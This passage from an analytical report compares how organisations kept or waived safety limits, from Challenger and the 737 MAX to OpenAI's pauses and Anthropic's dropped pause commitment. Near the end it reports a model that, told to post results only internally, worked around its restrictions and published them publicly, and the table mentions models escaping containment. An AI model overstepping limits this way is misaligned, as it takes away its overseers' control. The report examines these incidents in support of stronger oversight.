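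Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The company replaced the commitment with published safety goals and regular risk reports.

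The argument depends on how competitors respond. Let *a* be the chance that the careful developer causes a disaster if it continues, and *b* the chance that its rivals cause one. If the careful developer pauses, the rivals' chance changes to *b*′, perhaps because they gain its customers or because nobody is left to set a good example. For small probabilities, pausing alone reduces the total risk when:

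*a* > *b*′ − *b*

Suppose a company's own system carries a 2% risk, and pausing it would raise the risk from rivals from 3% to 4%. The pause would then cut the total risk from about 5% to 4%. If the pause would instead raise the rivals' risk to 6%, the total would go up. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and a company that profits from continuing has a motive to overestimate the risk from rivals if it pauses.

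Critics object that competition was the pressure the promise was supposed to withstand, so a promise that lapses because rivals keep going is of little use. A more practical objection is that, if there is no fixed threshold, risk can increase in small steps without anyone ever having to stop.

Unlike Mulloy with his waivers, Anthropic made its change openly, so outsiders could object. The change still let the company avoid a later breach by altering the rule first. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August, around the time of OpenAI's first pause, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and said a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. That judgement could be sound, but Anthropic again decided for itself whether the condition was met.

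The competitive argument is much weaker for a fielded military system. A commander who moves the battery to confirmed engagement loses some speed in one place, but that does not make rival countries more reckless. A defence ministry should still guard against loosening its limits for convenience. It could require that any relaxation take effect only after a fixed period, and never while the system is in breach.

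### The cases side by side

| Case | Limit | Who held the authority | Evidence at the time | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | No launch until engineers resolved the nozzle-joint problem or could rule it out for the flight | The booster project manager | Damage on nearly every flight; engineers' warnings about cold | Waived the limit seven times, including for Challenger |
| Nimrod XV230 | Every hazard shown to be acceptable | The ministry's project team | Many hazards still open | Accepted the safety case with no restriction |
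| Boeing 737 MAX | No fixed level of risk that required grounding | The FAA | One crash and a forecast of many more | Instructed pilots; grounded the aircraft after a second crash |
| Cruise | Permits that the state could suspend separately | California's DMV | Crashes, then an injury and disputed disclosure | Halved the fleet, then required safety drivers |
| OpenAI | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | The company's leaders | Signs of dangerous capability; models escaping containment | Paused twice, then resumed with tighter security |
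| Anthropic | A pause if safeguards fell behind | The company | Its own assessment of risks and competitors | Removed the unilateral commitment |

In the first three cases, the organisation that decided whether to continue was also responsible for delivering or approving the aircraft. Cruise's regulator was not responsible for the company's schedule, and it acted within weeks of a serious injury. OpenAI is a partial exception because it stopped its own work, but it did so briefly and after public incidents.

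Missing evidence alone rarely led to a restriction. The open hazards on the Nimrod had no effect on its flights, and the FAA acted decisively only after a second crash. The clearest exception is OpenAI's precaution on 7 August, which tightened the rules in response to a danger that no one had yet confirmed.

### Limits that worked without an inquiry

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so the record leaves out most of the limits that held. Suppose that programmes reach 1,000 limits, respect 950 and waive 50, and that five of the waivers end in an accident. Inquiries would examine those five cases and find a waiver in every one, although 95% of the limits held. They would also miss the 45 waivers that ended well, which lead people to believe that waiving a limit is safe.

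The Challenger inquiry describes a limit that held. On 27 January, the day before the accident, NASA's mission managers called off the launch because of high crosswinds. Wind speed is easy to measure, nobody had to prove that the shuttle would crash, and the expected delay was only a day. The decision also moved the launch to a much colder morning. A programme that postpones an activity to obey one limit should therefore recheck its other limits for the new conditions.

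Nuclear operators that reduce power after an instrument fails, and airlines that withdraw an aircraft's automatic-landing status, rarely make the news. The AI industry has some quiet examples as well. The Next Web reports that OpenAI tightened its controls in June 2026 as its models approached the framework's top level for biology, although no accident had forced the decision. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because, in the words of its head of safety systems, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

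OpenAI also suspended its own staff's access to a model that had misbehaved in ways earlier tests had missed. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to an internal channel. Where earlier models would have given up, it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on a public site. The company built new tests from these failures before restoring access, which is close to Eide and Holt's rule that recertification must include the confirmed failure.

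These examples come largely from the company that benefits from them, and nobody knows how many limits it relaxed in the same months. Defence programmes could collect better evidence by recording every trigger a system meets, how long the response took, and whether somebody overrode it, including overrides that did no harm. After a few years, a reviewer could work out how often the limits held and which commanders or programmes waived them most.
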